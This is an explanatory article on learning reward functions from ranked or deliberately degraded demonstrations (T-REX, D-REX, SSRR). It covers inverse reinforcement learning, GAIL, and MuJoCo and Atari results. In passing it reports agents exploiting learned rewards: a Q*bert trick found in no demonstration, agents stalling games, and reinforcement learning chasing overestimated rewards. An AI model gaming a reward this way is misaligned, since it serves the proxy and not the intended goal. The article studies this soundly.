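# Inferring rewards from ranked or deliberately degraded demonstrations

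## Why copying a demonstrator rarely beats the demonstrator

Imitation learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of a *demonstrator*, either a person or another program, performing it. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They could drive competently, but did not believe they could write down how to weigh a safe following distance against speed, lane changes and other factors.

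A learner that copies a demonstrator usually picks up the demonstrator's mistakes along with the skill. Three related methods try to avoid this. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which learns from recordings ranked from worst to best. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) followed with D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which creates the ranking by adding noise to a copy of the demonstrator. SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression) later refined this approach. All three methods infer what the task rewards from the differences between better and worse recordings, then train the learner on the inferred reward.

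### Terms, and a cart in a corridor

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the joint angles of a robot or the picture on a game screen. An *action* is what the agent does there, after which the environment moves, with some probability, to a next state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory* is one recorded run: a sequence of states and, where available, actions. A *reward function* $r$ attaches a number to each state (or to each state and action). The *return* of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

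$$J(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t)$$

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. In imitation learning, the learner cannot observe the true reward, but the experimenters usually can. They score the learned policy by its return under the true reward, called the *ground-truth return*.

Suppose a cart drives down a 10-metre corridor with several doors ajar, and the true reward is +1 per metre covered and −3 per door knocked. Without discounting, the return is a weighted sum of *feature counts*, which here are the total metres covered and doors knocked in a trajectory. The demonstrator covers all 10 metres but knocks one door, so it earns 10 − 3 = 7. Driving the same distance without knocking a door would earn 10, the most the corridor allows. Can a learner that has only the demonstrator's recordings learn to earn the missing 3 points?

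### Copying the actions

*Behavioural cloning* is the most direct form of imitation. It treats each recorded pair of state and action as a training example and fits a policy by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that maximize $\prod \pi(a \mid s)$ over all recorded pairs. This objective does not distinguish the steering that carried the cart forward from the steering that drove it into the door, so the clone reproduces both.

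A policy cloned from demonstrations often does worse than the demonstrator. A small error puts the clone in a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to follow and is likely to err again. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) wrote that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data because these errors compound.

A clone can do somewhat better than its demonstrator if the demonstrator's mistakes are rare and random. Suppose the cart drifts into a particular door in one run out of ten. A policy that always takes the most common action at that spot will avoid hitting the door. But choosing the most common action doesn't correct mistakes that the demonstrator makes habitually.

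### Inferring a reward that justifies the behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) seems to avoid this problem. The learner infers the reward function behind the demonstrator's actions and then optimises it, instead of copying the actions. If it recovered the rewards of +1 and −3, reinforcement learning would find the right way to handle the doors.

IRL rarely beats the demonstrator because it usually picks the reward by assuming that the demonstrations are optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and later work mostly kept the assumption. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly assume that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy. In the probabilistic version they use, trajectories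 with a higher return are exponentially more likely, and the learner selects the reward that makes the demonstrations as likely as possible.

Under the strict version, the cart's reward weights must make "10 metres, one knock" the best drive available. That drive must score at least as high as 10 metres with no knocks, so the weight on knocks cannot be negative. It must also score at least as high as 10 metres with two knocks, so the weight cannot be positive. The weight on knocks must therefore be zero, while the weight on metres can be any non-negative number. This rules out the true weights, because the method assumes the demonstrator was right. An agent trained on the remaining weights has no reason to avoid doors.

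Probabilistic IRL tolerates mistakes better. In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that maximum entropy IRL, its best-known form, can handle limited and occasional ones. But it still looks for a reward that justifies the demonstrations as a whole. When the reward is linear in the features, it fits the weights so that the modelled behaviour has the same average feature counts as the demonstrations, so if the demonstrator averages one knock, the model does too.

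A second difficulty is that too many rewards fit the demonstrations, even when the demonstrator is perfect. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has the same return, so any behaviour is optimal. The same is true if each move from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$ gives a reward of $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $h$ is any of the infinitely many bounded functions of the state. Over an endless discounted run, the terms cancel and leave $-h(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Adding such a term to a meaningful reward also leaves its best policy unchanged, so ruling out the rewards that make every policy optimal does not isolate the true one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

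Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed breaking the tie by choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from all others. This is reasonable if the observed policy is good, but for the cart it means choosing the reward that most favours a drive that includes a knock.

### Matching counts, and matching everything

Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by not depending on the recovered reward at all. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $w$, and wrote $\mu(\pi)$ for the expected feature counts of a policy and $\mu_E$ for those of the demonstrator. Their algorithm starts from a random policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is negligible.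 A mixture of the collected policies then has nearly the demonstrator's feature counts, and this suffices, because

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 .$$

If the learner's counts are close to the demonstrator's, their returns are also close, whatever the weights. This holds even if the demonstrator isn't optimal. But Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2008) that the learner is guaranteed to do almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". A cart that matches the demonstrator's 10 metres and one knock earns 7, the same as the demonstrator. If the true penalty for a knock were 5 instead of 3, both would earn 5.

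Adversarial methods don't need the list of features. GAIL, by Ho and Ermon, trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate whether a state-action pair came from the learner or the demonstrator. This training alternates with reinforcement learning steps that reward the policy for pairs the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so GAIL ends with a policy but no usable reward. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as IRL. AIRL, by Fu and colleagues, builds the discriminator from a learned function $f$ and the policy's action probabilities, $D = e^{f}/(e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s))$, so that $f$ can serve as a reward after training.

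Ho and Ermon also proved the ceiling in its most general form. A policy's *occupancy measure* $\rho(s,a)$ is the discounted frequency with which it visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. If IRL can choose any reward function, with no penalty for complexity, then reinforcement learning on its output yields a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Expected return is $\sum \rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so the learned policy earns the same return as the demonstrator under every reward function, including the unspecified true one.

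GAIL only approximates this match, by minimising a statistical distance (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) between the two occupancy measures, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still describes it in those terms. If the demonstrator is flawed, GAIL's target is flawed too, which *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) lists as a known weakness. AIRL does produce a reward, but in its simplest form the ideal $f$ equals the logarithm of the probability that the expert would take the action. This rewards acting like the expert, and Fu and colleagues found cases in which it merely encouraged mimicry after the environment had changed. Their remedy, a reward that depends only on the state, is meant for transfer to new environments and still assumes an optimal demonstrator.

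Accepting the expert's performance as a ceiling was reasonable in Ho and Ermon's experiments because their experts were already strong. They trained the experts with reinforcement learning on the true objective, then scored learners on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. GAIL almost always reached at least 0.7 on the harder locomotion tasks.

### The test environments, with weak demonstrators

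Most of the evidence on the ranking methods comes from two families of simulated tasks. In the locomotion tasks, which run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, the policy controls the joints of HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner), Hopper (a single leg) or Ant (four legs), and the aim is to move forward as fast as possible without falling over. The Atari tasks are old console video games, including Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, in which the policy typically receives only screen images and chooses joystick actions. Both families have a true reward (forward progress or game score) that experimenters can hide during learning and then use for evaluation. Experimenters can also produce a demonstrator of almost any quality by stopping a reinforcement learning agent partway through its training.

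In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues gave weak demonstrations to GAIL and to BCO (behavioural cloning from observation), a variant of cloning that works without recorded actions. On the MuJoCo tasks, the two methods usually failed to beat the average demonstration. BCO also scored below the demonstrations' average on all eight Atari games. In Breakout, the demonstrations averaged 14.5 points and the best reached 32, while BCO scored 13 and GAIL 0.28. GAIL beat the average only in Space Invaders, where it scored about 370 points, compared with an average of 333 and a best of 600 for the demonstrations.

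Earlier tests had found that adversarial IRL fails on these Atari games even with near-optimal demonstrations, so a score of 0.28 reflects a failure to train properly more than a limit set by the demonstrator. The MuJoCo results are better evidence of that limit, since GAIL is known to work there when the expert is good.

### Earlier ways past the demonstrator

Before 2019, people had trained policies that outperformed the demonstrator, but always by using something the demonstrations lack. The simplest addition is the true reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning can use to improve a cloned policy. This helps only when someone can specify the reward.

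Syed and Schapire needed only the sign of each feature. They treated learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an adversary picks non-negative feature weights, summing to one, that make the policy compare as badly as possible with the expert's. Each round of their algorithm shifts weight towards the features on which the current policy compares worst. The final policy's return is at least the expert's return plus the value of the game, which is never negative, minus a small approximation error.

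For the cart, metres have a positive sign and knocks a negative one, so a clean 10-metre drive is never worse than the demonstrator's, and is strictly better if knocks have any weight. The formal guarantee is limited, however, because the adversary can put all the weight on metres, where the two drives tie, making the value of the game zero. The value is positive only if some policy improves on the demonstrator in every feature at once. The method also requires hand-made features with known signs, and it has to solve the whole decision problem again in each round. That is practical in the toy driving game used in the experiments, but much less so for raw screen images, where no one can say whether a given pixel is good or bad.

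The other supplement was human judgement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of trajectories while the policy was still learning, and fitted a reward to their choices. This scaled to Atari, but the T-REX paper reports that it required thousands of labels and constant supervision throughout training. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues combined such comparisons with demonstrations, but the results were often well below the demonstrator despite thousands of queries. Brown and colleagues attribute this to a term in the training loss that favours the demonstrator's actions over all alternatives. This term is the imitation part of the method, and it again limits the policy to the demonstrator's level. Their own method keeps the comparisons, drops that term, and needs one rough ordering of a small set of recordings, made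 before training begins.

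## Learning a reward from ranked trajectories (T-REX)

T-REX starts from a list of trajectories $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$, ordered from worst to best. It fits a reward function under which better trajectories have higher returns, then trains a policy on that reward with reinforcement learning. The trajectories only need to contain states, so a video without the player's inputs is enough. A person can supply the ordering by comparing recordings two at a time or rating each one on a scale. Brown and colleagues point out that even when the ordering comes from numerical scores, the learner must still infer why some trajectories are better than others.

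An ordering can rule out rewards that standard IRL cannot. Suppose the cart from the previous section has made three drives down the corridor:

- 10 metres with one knock (true return 7)
- 6 metres with no knocks (true return 6)
- 10 metres with two knocks (true return 4)

Write $w_m$ for the weight on a metre and $w_k$ for the weight on a knock. The one-knock drive ranks above the two-knock drive, so $w_k$ must be negative, whereas standard IRL forced it to zero. The one-knock drive also ranks above the short drive, which gives $w_k > -4w_m$. The short drive ranks above the two-knock drive, which gives $w_k < -2w_m$. A knock therefore cancels the reward for 2 to 4 metres of progress, and the true figure is 3. Every reward in that range gives a clean 10-metre drive a higher return than any of the three recorded drives, although nobody demonstrated one. A reward of zero everywhere, which standard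 IRL cannot rule out, would tie all three drives and so contradict the ranking.

### The pairwise ranking loss

For screen images there is no short list of features to weigh, so T-REX uses a neural network $\hat r_\theta(s)$ that takes in a state and outputs a reward. Adding up its outputs along a trajectory gives the predicted return $\hat J_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}\hat r_\theta(s)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns two predicted returns into a probability that $\tau_j$ is the better trajectory:

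$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of $-\log P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)$ over all pairs in which $\tau_j$ ranks higher. This makes reward learning an ordinary classification problem, and the learner doesn't have to act in the environment to solve it.

Suppose the network predicts a return of 2.0 for the worse trajectory of a pair and 3.5 for the better one. The probability is $P = e^{3.5}/(e^{2.0}+e^{3.5}) = 0.82$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.82 = 0.20$. If the two predictions were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Equal predictions give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The gradient that widens the gap between the returns is proportional to $1-P$, so it is about four and a half times as large for the swapped predictions as for the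 correctly ordered ones.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two returns, so it doesn't fully determine the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten turns the gap of 1.5 into 15 and brings the loss close to zero, but the best policy stays the same. Adding a constant to every state's reward doesn't change the loss if the two trajectories are equally long. It can change the policy, though, if the game can end early, because a positive constant encourages the agent to survive and a negative one encourages it to finish.

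The labels also carry little information. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) object that a binary comparison conveys only one bit, so it doesn't show how much better one run is or whether either is good. They propose asking people for ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". A full ranking recovers some of the missing information, since the runs in between bound the size of each difference, as the short drive did for the cart.

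Getting every comparison right does not guarantee a sensible reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* with a task that has one state and three actions, of which only action A earns a reward. One demonstrator always chooses A, two almost always choose B and occasionally choose A, and one always chooses C. The data contain three comparisons, all correct, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the one who chooses C.

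Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one, so any reward given to A leaves less for B. Putting all the reward on B fits two of the comparisons well and ties the third, while putting it all on A fits one well and the other two only barely. If the B-choosers pick A one time in a hundred, the total loss is 1.33 with the reward on B and 1.69 with the reward on A, so training rewards the wrong action.

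This example depends on conditions that T-REX does not normally meet. Its network has no fixed total reward to divide up, and a full ranking would also compare the A-chooser with the B-choosers. Adding those two comparisons is enough to make A the best fit again. The example still matters when people collect comparisons piecemeal, because the fitted reward depends on which pairs are in the data and how often they appear, as well as on whether the labels are right.

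### Snippets

Twelve demonstrations give only $12\times 11/2 = 66$ pairs, which is very little data for training a neural network. T-REX therefore trains on *snippets*, short segments of equal length cut from two trajectories, and gives each snippet the rank of the trajectory it came from. For the locomotion tasks, Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets from runs of 1,000 steps. For most Atari games they drew 6,000 pairs, each 50 to 100 observations long. D-REX and SSRR use snippets too, and Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) write in the SSRR paper, *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, that snippets increase the amount of data.

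Comparing random segments makes some labels wrong, because a good run can contain bad segments and a bad run can contain good ones. Suppose we cut the cart's one-knock and two-knock drives into five 2-metre pieces each, with no more than one knock in a piece. A random piece of the better drive contains a knock one time in five, and a random piece of the worse drive is clean three times in five. The label is therefore wrong for 12% of pairs and right for 32%. In the other 56%, the two pieces are equally good. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so with enough pairs the network should still learn that knocks are bad.

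This method has more difficulty with a run that is better because it lasted longer. The one-knock drive beats the 6-metre drive only by going further. Every 2-metre piece of the short drive earns at least as much reward as any piece of the longer one, so whenever the two pieces differ in quality, the label favours the worse one.

Atari games raise a further problem because their screens change as the game progresses. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall, so the last minute of a poor game may show more missing bricks than the first minute of a good one. Training on that pair would push the network to give an intact wall a higher reward. To avoid such pairs, the Atari version picks a random snippet from the worse run, starting at time $t_i$, and then a snippet from the better run that starts at the same time or later ($t_i\le t_j$). Brown and colleagues found that this worked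 better than random pairing, and they suggest that it also encourages rewards that rise steadily as the player makes progress. Consistent with this, among the Breakout screens they examined, the one with the highest predicted reward had many bricks missing and the one with the lowest had none.

The rule causes problems in tasks where a player's position can worsen. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPLASH!* that it prevents the reward from falling below its starting level, even when the player is losing. They are criticizing D-REX, which uses the same rule. They add that snippets from a long task may show different subtasks, which makes comparing them meaningless. This is hardly a problem in HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the agent repeats one motion throughout and a short snippet captures it many times.

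SPLASH instead compares whole runs, keeping one time step in 40. In a simulated game of capture-the-flag, its predicted returns followed the true score more closely than D-REX's. Part of this advantage may come from extra information, since SPLASH uses the game score to discard any pair whose ranking contradicts it. Crowley and colleagues did not train a policy on the learned reward, so their result doesn't show whether a learner could use it to beat its demonstrator.

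Brown and colleagues had already found that training on short snippets failed in Enduro, a racing game, where the resulting agent scored no points. They replaced the snippets with 2,000 pairs of whole runs, keeping only every third, fourth, fifth or sixth frame.

### From the learned reward to a policy

For the locomotion tasks, T-REX trains an *ensemble* of five reward networks, each on its own random set of snippet pairs, to reduce overfitting. Each network has three layers of 256 units. The loss does not fix the scale of the reward, so one network's outputs may be far larger than another's. T-REX therefore divides each network's outputs by their standard deviation before averaging across networks. For Atari, Brown and colleagues describe a single convolutional network that reads four consecutive frames. They pass its output through a sigmoid, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so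 every extra step of play adds to the learned return.

A reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the learned reward. Brown and colleagues used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and trained on each Atari game for 50 million frames, though other algorithms would also work. *TROFI* (2025) keeps T-REX's loss and its training on partial trajectories, but uses the learned reward to label a fixed dataset.

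On the locomotion tasks, the agent also received the simulator's control penalty, which discourages large joint forces, so part of its reward was hand-written rather than inferred from the ranking. Brown and colleagues checked that the penalty alone does not make the robots move forward, so the incentive to do so must have come from the ranking.

T-REX does not update the reward during this stage. As the policy improves, it reaches states that appear in no demonstration, and the same network has to score them. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) calls this a weakness of both T-REX and D-REX. Christiano and colleagues had addressed it by collecting new human comparisons throughout training.

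### Results on the locomotion tasks

To make demonstrations for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, Brown and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the true reward for 500 steps, saved a copy every five steps and recorded one run from each copy. They sorted the runs by ground-truth return and gave T-REX only the worst, in overlapping sets called stages. For HalfCheetah, stage 1 contained the worst 9 runs, stage 2 the worst 12 and stage 3 the worst 24.

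The table gives the distance travelled by the best demonstration in each set and by three trained agents. The learned policies' scores are means over 25 trials from five PPO runs. The last column is for PPO trained on the true reward.

| Task and stage | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX | PPO on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 8.4 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
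| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 26.3 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX succeeded most clearly on HalfCheetah, where it beat the best demonstration at every stage while GAIL fell well short of it each time. Training on the learned reward still worked less well than training on the true one. With stage 3 demonstrations, T-REX reached 72% of the distance that PPO covered with the true reward. With stage 1 demonstrations it reached only 24%, although that was almost four times as far as the best demonstration.

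On Hopper, T-REX nearly matched the true reward at stages 1 and 3. But GAIL, which had no ranking, also beat the best demonstration at every stage, and at stage 2 it travelled slightly further than T-REX. This is an exception to the ceiling described in the previous section, and the T-REX paper does not explain it. Beating the demonstrations on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that the ranking was responsible, and T-REX's margin over GAIL at stages 1 and 3 is better evidence.

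T-REX failed on Ant. At stage 2 it covered 7 units, compared with 27 for BCO, 55 for the best demonstration and 182 for PPO with the true reward. At stage 1 it beat the best demonstration but covered only 5 units, far short of the 182 that a good policy reaches. Brown and colleagues attribute the stage 2 result to the learned reward, which correlated less well with the true reward than it did on the other two tasks.

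### Results on Atari

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 full episodes played by partly trained PPO agents and again ranked them by true score. They masked the score and the number of lives on the screen to keep the reward network from simply learning to read them. In some games they also masked other parts of the display, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest and the inventory in Hero.

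The next table compares the best of the 12 demonstrations with T-REX's average score. It also includes results from a later test in which crowd workers supplied the rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
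| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four (Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro and Q*bert). Even so, its Pong agent lost on average, and its very high Q*bert score came from a repeatable trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. In Hero, T-REX scored zero, although the demonstrations averaged 6,742 points.

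For each figure in the table, Brown and colleagues trained with three random seeds, averaged the score over 30 games for each seed, and reported the highest average. The table therefore shows what the method can achieve rather than how a typical run performs. Choosing the best run also requires the true score, which a real user of T-REX would not have. The paper doesn't report the spread between seeds for Atari, but in four games the agent scored higher with the flawed crowd ranking than with the perfect one, which suggests the spread was large.

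Later work by two of the same researchers supports the main finding on five of the games. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, reused the same 12 demonstrations for these games. T-REX learns a single reward function, whereas their method, Bayesian REX, samples many reward functions in proportion to how well each explains the ranking. An agent trained on the average of these rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games, scoring 391 points in Breakout and 488 in Enduro. T-REX's learned reward had tracked the true score well in these five games, so the result is not evidence about Hero or Pong.

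Bayesian REX also measures how much uncertainty about the reward remains after ranking. When Brown, Coleman and colleagues trained the Enduro agent on the single most probable reward instead of the average reward, its score fell from 488 to 135, even though both rewards came from the same 12 ranked games. In Breakout, the choice made almost no difference (393 against 391).

The T-REX paper also compares its Atari scores with those of Ibarz and colleagues, who had combined demonstrations with comparisons made during training. Their method used 3,400 preference labels per game, whereas T-REX needed at most 66. Their demonstrations were also 38 times better on average than those given to T-REX. Even so, T-REX scored higher in three of the seven games that both groups tested (Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest). Ibarz and colleagues scored higher in the other four, including Enduro (1,200) and Hero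 (35,000).

### Human players

A partly trained agent may not make the same kinds of mistakes as a person. Brown and colleagues therefore took recordings of novice players from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, removed those with duplicate scores and selected 12 for each of five games. They again ranked the recordings by true score and reported the best of three seeds.

T-REX beat the best human score in three of the five games. It scored 6,869 in Q*bert against the best novice's 875, 1,092 in Space Invaders against 470, and 20,000 in Video Pinball against 4,210. It fell short in the other two, scoring 551 in Ms Pacman against 1,360 and 0 in Montezuma's Revenge against 2,600. Both are maze games in which the player must balance several aims, such as collecting objects while avoiding enemies. Brown and colleagues note that Hero is the same kind of game. Crowley and colleagues offer a more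 specific explanation, that different parts of a long task are hard to compare, but nobody has tested this on these games by changing only how the pairs are made.

### Wrong rankings

All the scores so far, except those in the crowd columns, use a perfect ranking derived from the true reward. In practice, someone would have to supply the ranking and would make mistakes. Brown and colleagues simulated this on Hopper with the stage 1 demonstrations. They started from the correct order, swapped randomly chosen adjacent demonstrations, and measured the fraction of pairs that ended up in the wrong order. Over nine runs at each noise level, performance held up reasonably well until about 15% of pairs were wrong, then declined gradually.

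Nine demonstrations form 36 pairs, so a 15% error rate means about five pairs are ranked wrongly. These errors are also likely to be mild, because swapping neighbours mostly reverses runs of similar quality, and putting the worst run above the best takes many swaps. A tired or careless judge could make more serious mistakes at the same error rate.

The crowd-worker test is closer to real use. Brown and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, pairs of the Atari demonstrations and a short description of the game's aim. The workers saw each pair side by side and chose the better demonstration or answered "Not Sure". Each pair received six answers, and T-REX trained on the majority answer. Excluding pairs with a tie or a majority for "Not Sure" left between 54 and 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

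Many of the resulting labels were wrong. The paper's main text gives their accuracy as 63% to 88%, but its table lists 58.6% for Enduro. Random guessing would get 50%. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, again counting the best of three seeds.

Label accuracy did not by itself predict where T-REX would succeed. On Beam Rider, 34 of 54 labels were correct, and T-REX scored two and a half times as much as the best demonstration. On Enduro, 34 of 58 were correct, and it scored almost nothing. Hero had much more accurate labels, with 45 of 58 correct, but T-REX failed there too. It also failed on Hero with a perfect ranking, so better labels would not have helped. They would have helped on Enduro, where T-REX scored 587 with the true ranking.

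The small difference in accuracy between Beam Rider (63.0%) and Enduro (58.6%) seems unlikely to account for such different outcomes. The Beam Rider workers may have mostly confused runs of similar quality while the Enduro workers also misjudged very unequal ones, but the paper does not report which pairs they got wrong. The training data may also explain the gap, because Enduro was the only game that used whole runs instead of snippets.

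## What exceeding the demonstrator requires

A learner can exceed its demonstrator in three senses. Its policy may earn more reward than the average demonstration, which is how Brown and colleagues define improvement in the D-REX paper. Its policy may earn more reward than the best single demonstration, which they treat as a separate, stricter test. Or its learned reward may correctly score trajectories that are better than any in the training data, which is called *reward extrapolation*.

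On Space Invaders, GAIL scored higher than the average demonstration but not the best one. The best demonstration's score depends partly on luck, because in a game with random events, the best of twelve runs may score higher than an optimal policy does on average.

A policy can beat both the average and the best demonstration without reward extrapolation. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues trained agents on a reward of +1 for every time step, which contains no information from the demonstrations. These agents still beat the best demonstration in three of seven Atari games, scoring 5,584 in Beam Rider (the best demonstration scored 2,216), 69 in Breakout (59) and 17,074 in Q\*bert (850). In Space Invaders they beat only the average. They scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, where an agent can prolong the game indefinitely by doing nothing.

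A learner can also exceed the demonstrator by exploring. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adds to imitation learning a curiosity bonus that rewards the agent for visiting states away from the demonstrated ones. The resulting policies outperformed the expert on Atari and MuJoCo tasks without any ranking. A score above the demonstrator's is therefore weak evidence that a learner has worked out what the demonstrator was trying to do.

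### A sufficient condition for improvement

Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper gives a condition under which the learned policy is certain to beat the average demonstration. The true reward is $r(s) = w\cdot\phi(s) + e(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features, $w\cdot\phi(s)$ is the learned reward, and $e(s)$ is its error in state $s$. The features can be the activations of a neural network's last hidden layer, so the learned reward need not be simple. The absolute values of the weights $w$ must sum to at most one.

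Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy and $J(\mathcal D)$ the average return of the demonstrations. As before, $\mu(\pi)$ stands for a policy's expected discounted feature counts. The learned policy beats the average demonstration if

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal D) \;>\; \|\mu(\pi^*)-\mu(\hat\pi)\|_\infty \;+\; \frac{2\max_s |e(s)|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. The first term on the right is the *feature gap*, the largest difference in any one feature count between the optimal policy and the learned policy. The second term accounts for errors in the reward.

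The proof shows that the right side is an upper limit on the learned policy's own shortfall, $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$. That shortfall has two parts:

- The first part is $w\cdot(\mu(\pi^*)-\mu(\hat\pi))$, the difference in return under the learned reward. Because the weights sum to at most one in absolute value, it cannot exceed the feature gap.
- The second part is the difference between the two policies' discounted sums of $e$. The discount factors $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so each sum lies between $-\max|e|/(1-\gamma)$ and $+\max|e|/(1-\gamma)$. Two such sums can differ by at most twice that limit.

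If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than this upper limit, the learned policy must outperform the demonstrator. The same proof works for the best demonstration if its return replaces $J(\mathcal D)$, though the condition is then harder to meet.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount factors add up to 100. If the learned reward is wrong by 0.01 in its worst state, the error term is $2\times 0.01/0.01 = 2$. That is small compared with returns under the learned reward, which range from −100 to 100 if the features lie between 0 and 1. But if the reward is wrong by 0.5 in a single state, the error term rises to 100.

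The worst state may be one that no training trajectory visits. Suppose there is a stairwell at the end of the cart's corridor. None of the recorded drives reached it, so the learned reward there is whatever the network happens to output. The theorem still requires that output to be nearly right, however accurate the reward is in the corridor.

The proof requires somewhat less than this, because only the states that $\pi^*$ or $\hat\pi$ visits affect the two sums. But both policies are likely to visit states outside the training data. The optimal policy does so because it behaves better than any demonstrator, and the learned policy because reinforcement learning seeks out states with high predicted reward, including those where the prediction is too high.

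The feature gap also asks for more than is necessary. Brown and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can keep it small once the reward is right, but two equally good policies can have very different feature counts. A cart that keeps to the left wall and one that keeps to the right may earn the same return. It is enough for the learned policy to come within some amount $\delta$ of the highest possible return under the learned reward. The first part of the shortfall is then at most $\delta$, and the condition becomes

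$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal D) \;>\; \delta + \frac{2\max_s|e(s)|}{1-\gamma}.$$

Even in this form, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A learned reward ten times larger than the true one has the same best policy but a large $e$. The ranking loss does not fix the reward's scale, so $e$ is only meaningful after rescaling the learned reward to fit the true one as closely as possible.

The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is poor. With $\gamma=0.99$ and perfect optimisation ($\delta=0$), a demonstrator 50 points short of optimal allows an error of almost 0.25 in every state, while one that is 1 point short allows less than 0.005. Barely trained demonstrators, such as those in stage 1 of HalfCheetah, are therefore an easy test of the learned reward.

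### What a ranking adds

Theorem 1 applies to any learned reward, whether or not it came from a ranking. Brown and colleagues argue that ranking makes the reward more accurate, and they support this with two propositions.

Proposition 1 comes from Castro, Li and Zhang's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*. Castro wrote the paper in 2011, put it aside after a conference rejected it, and posted it in 2019 because Brown wanted to cite the proposition. The proposition concerns an agent with three actions, each leading to a different state. One action is the best, and one of the other two is far worse than the other. A reward of 1 for the best state and 0 for the other two explains the expert's choice perfectly but makes the two inferior actions look equally bad. Ranking the three states rules out this reward.

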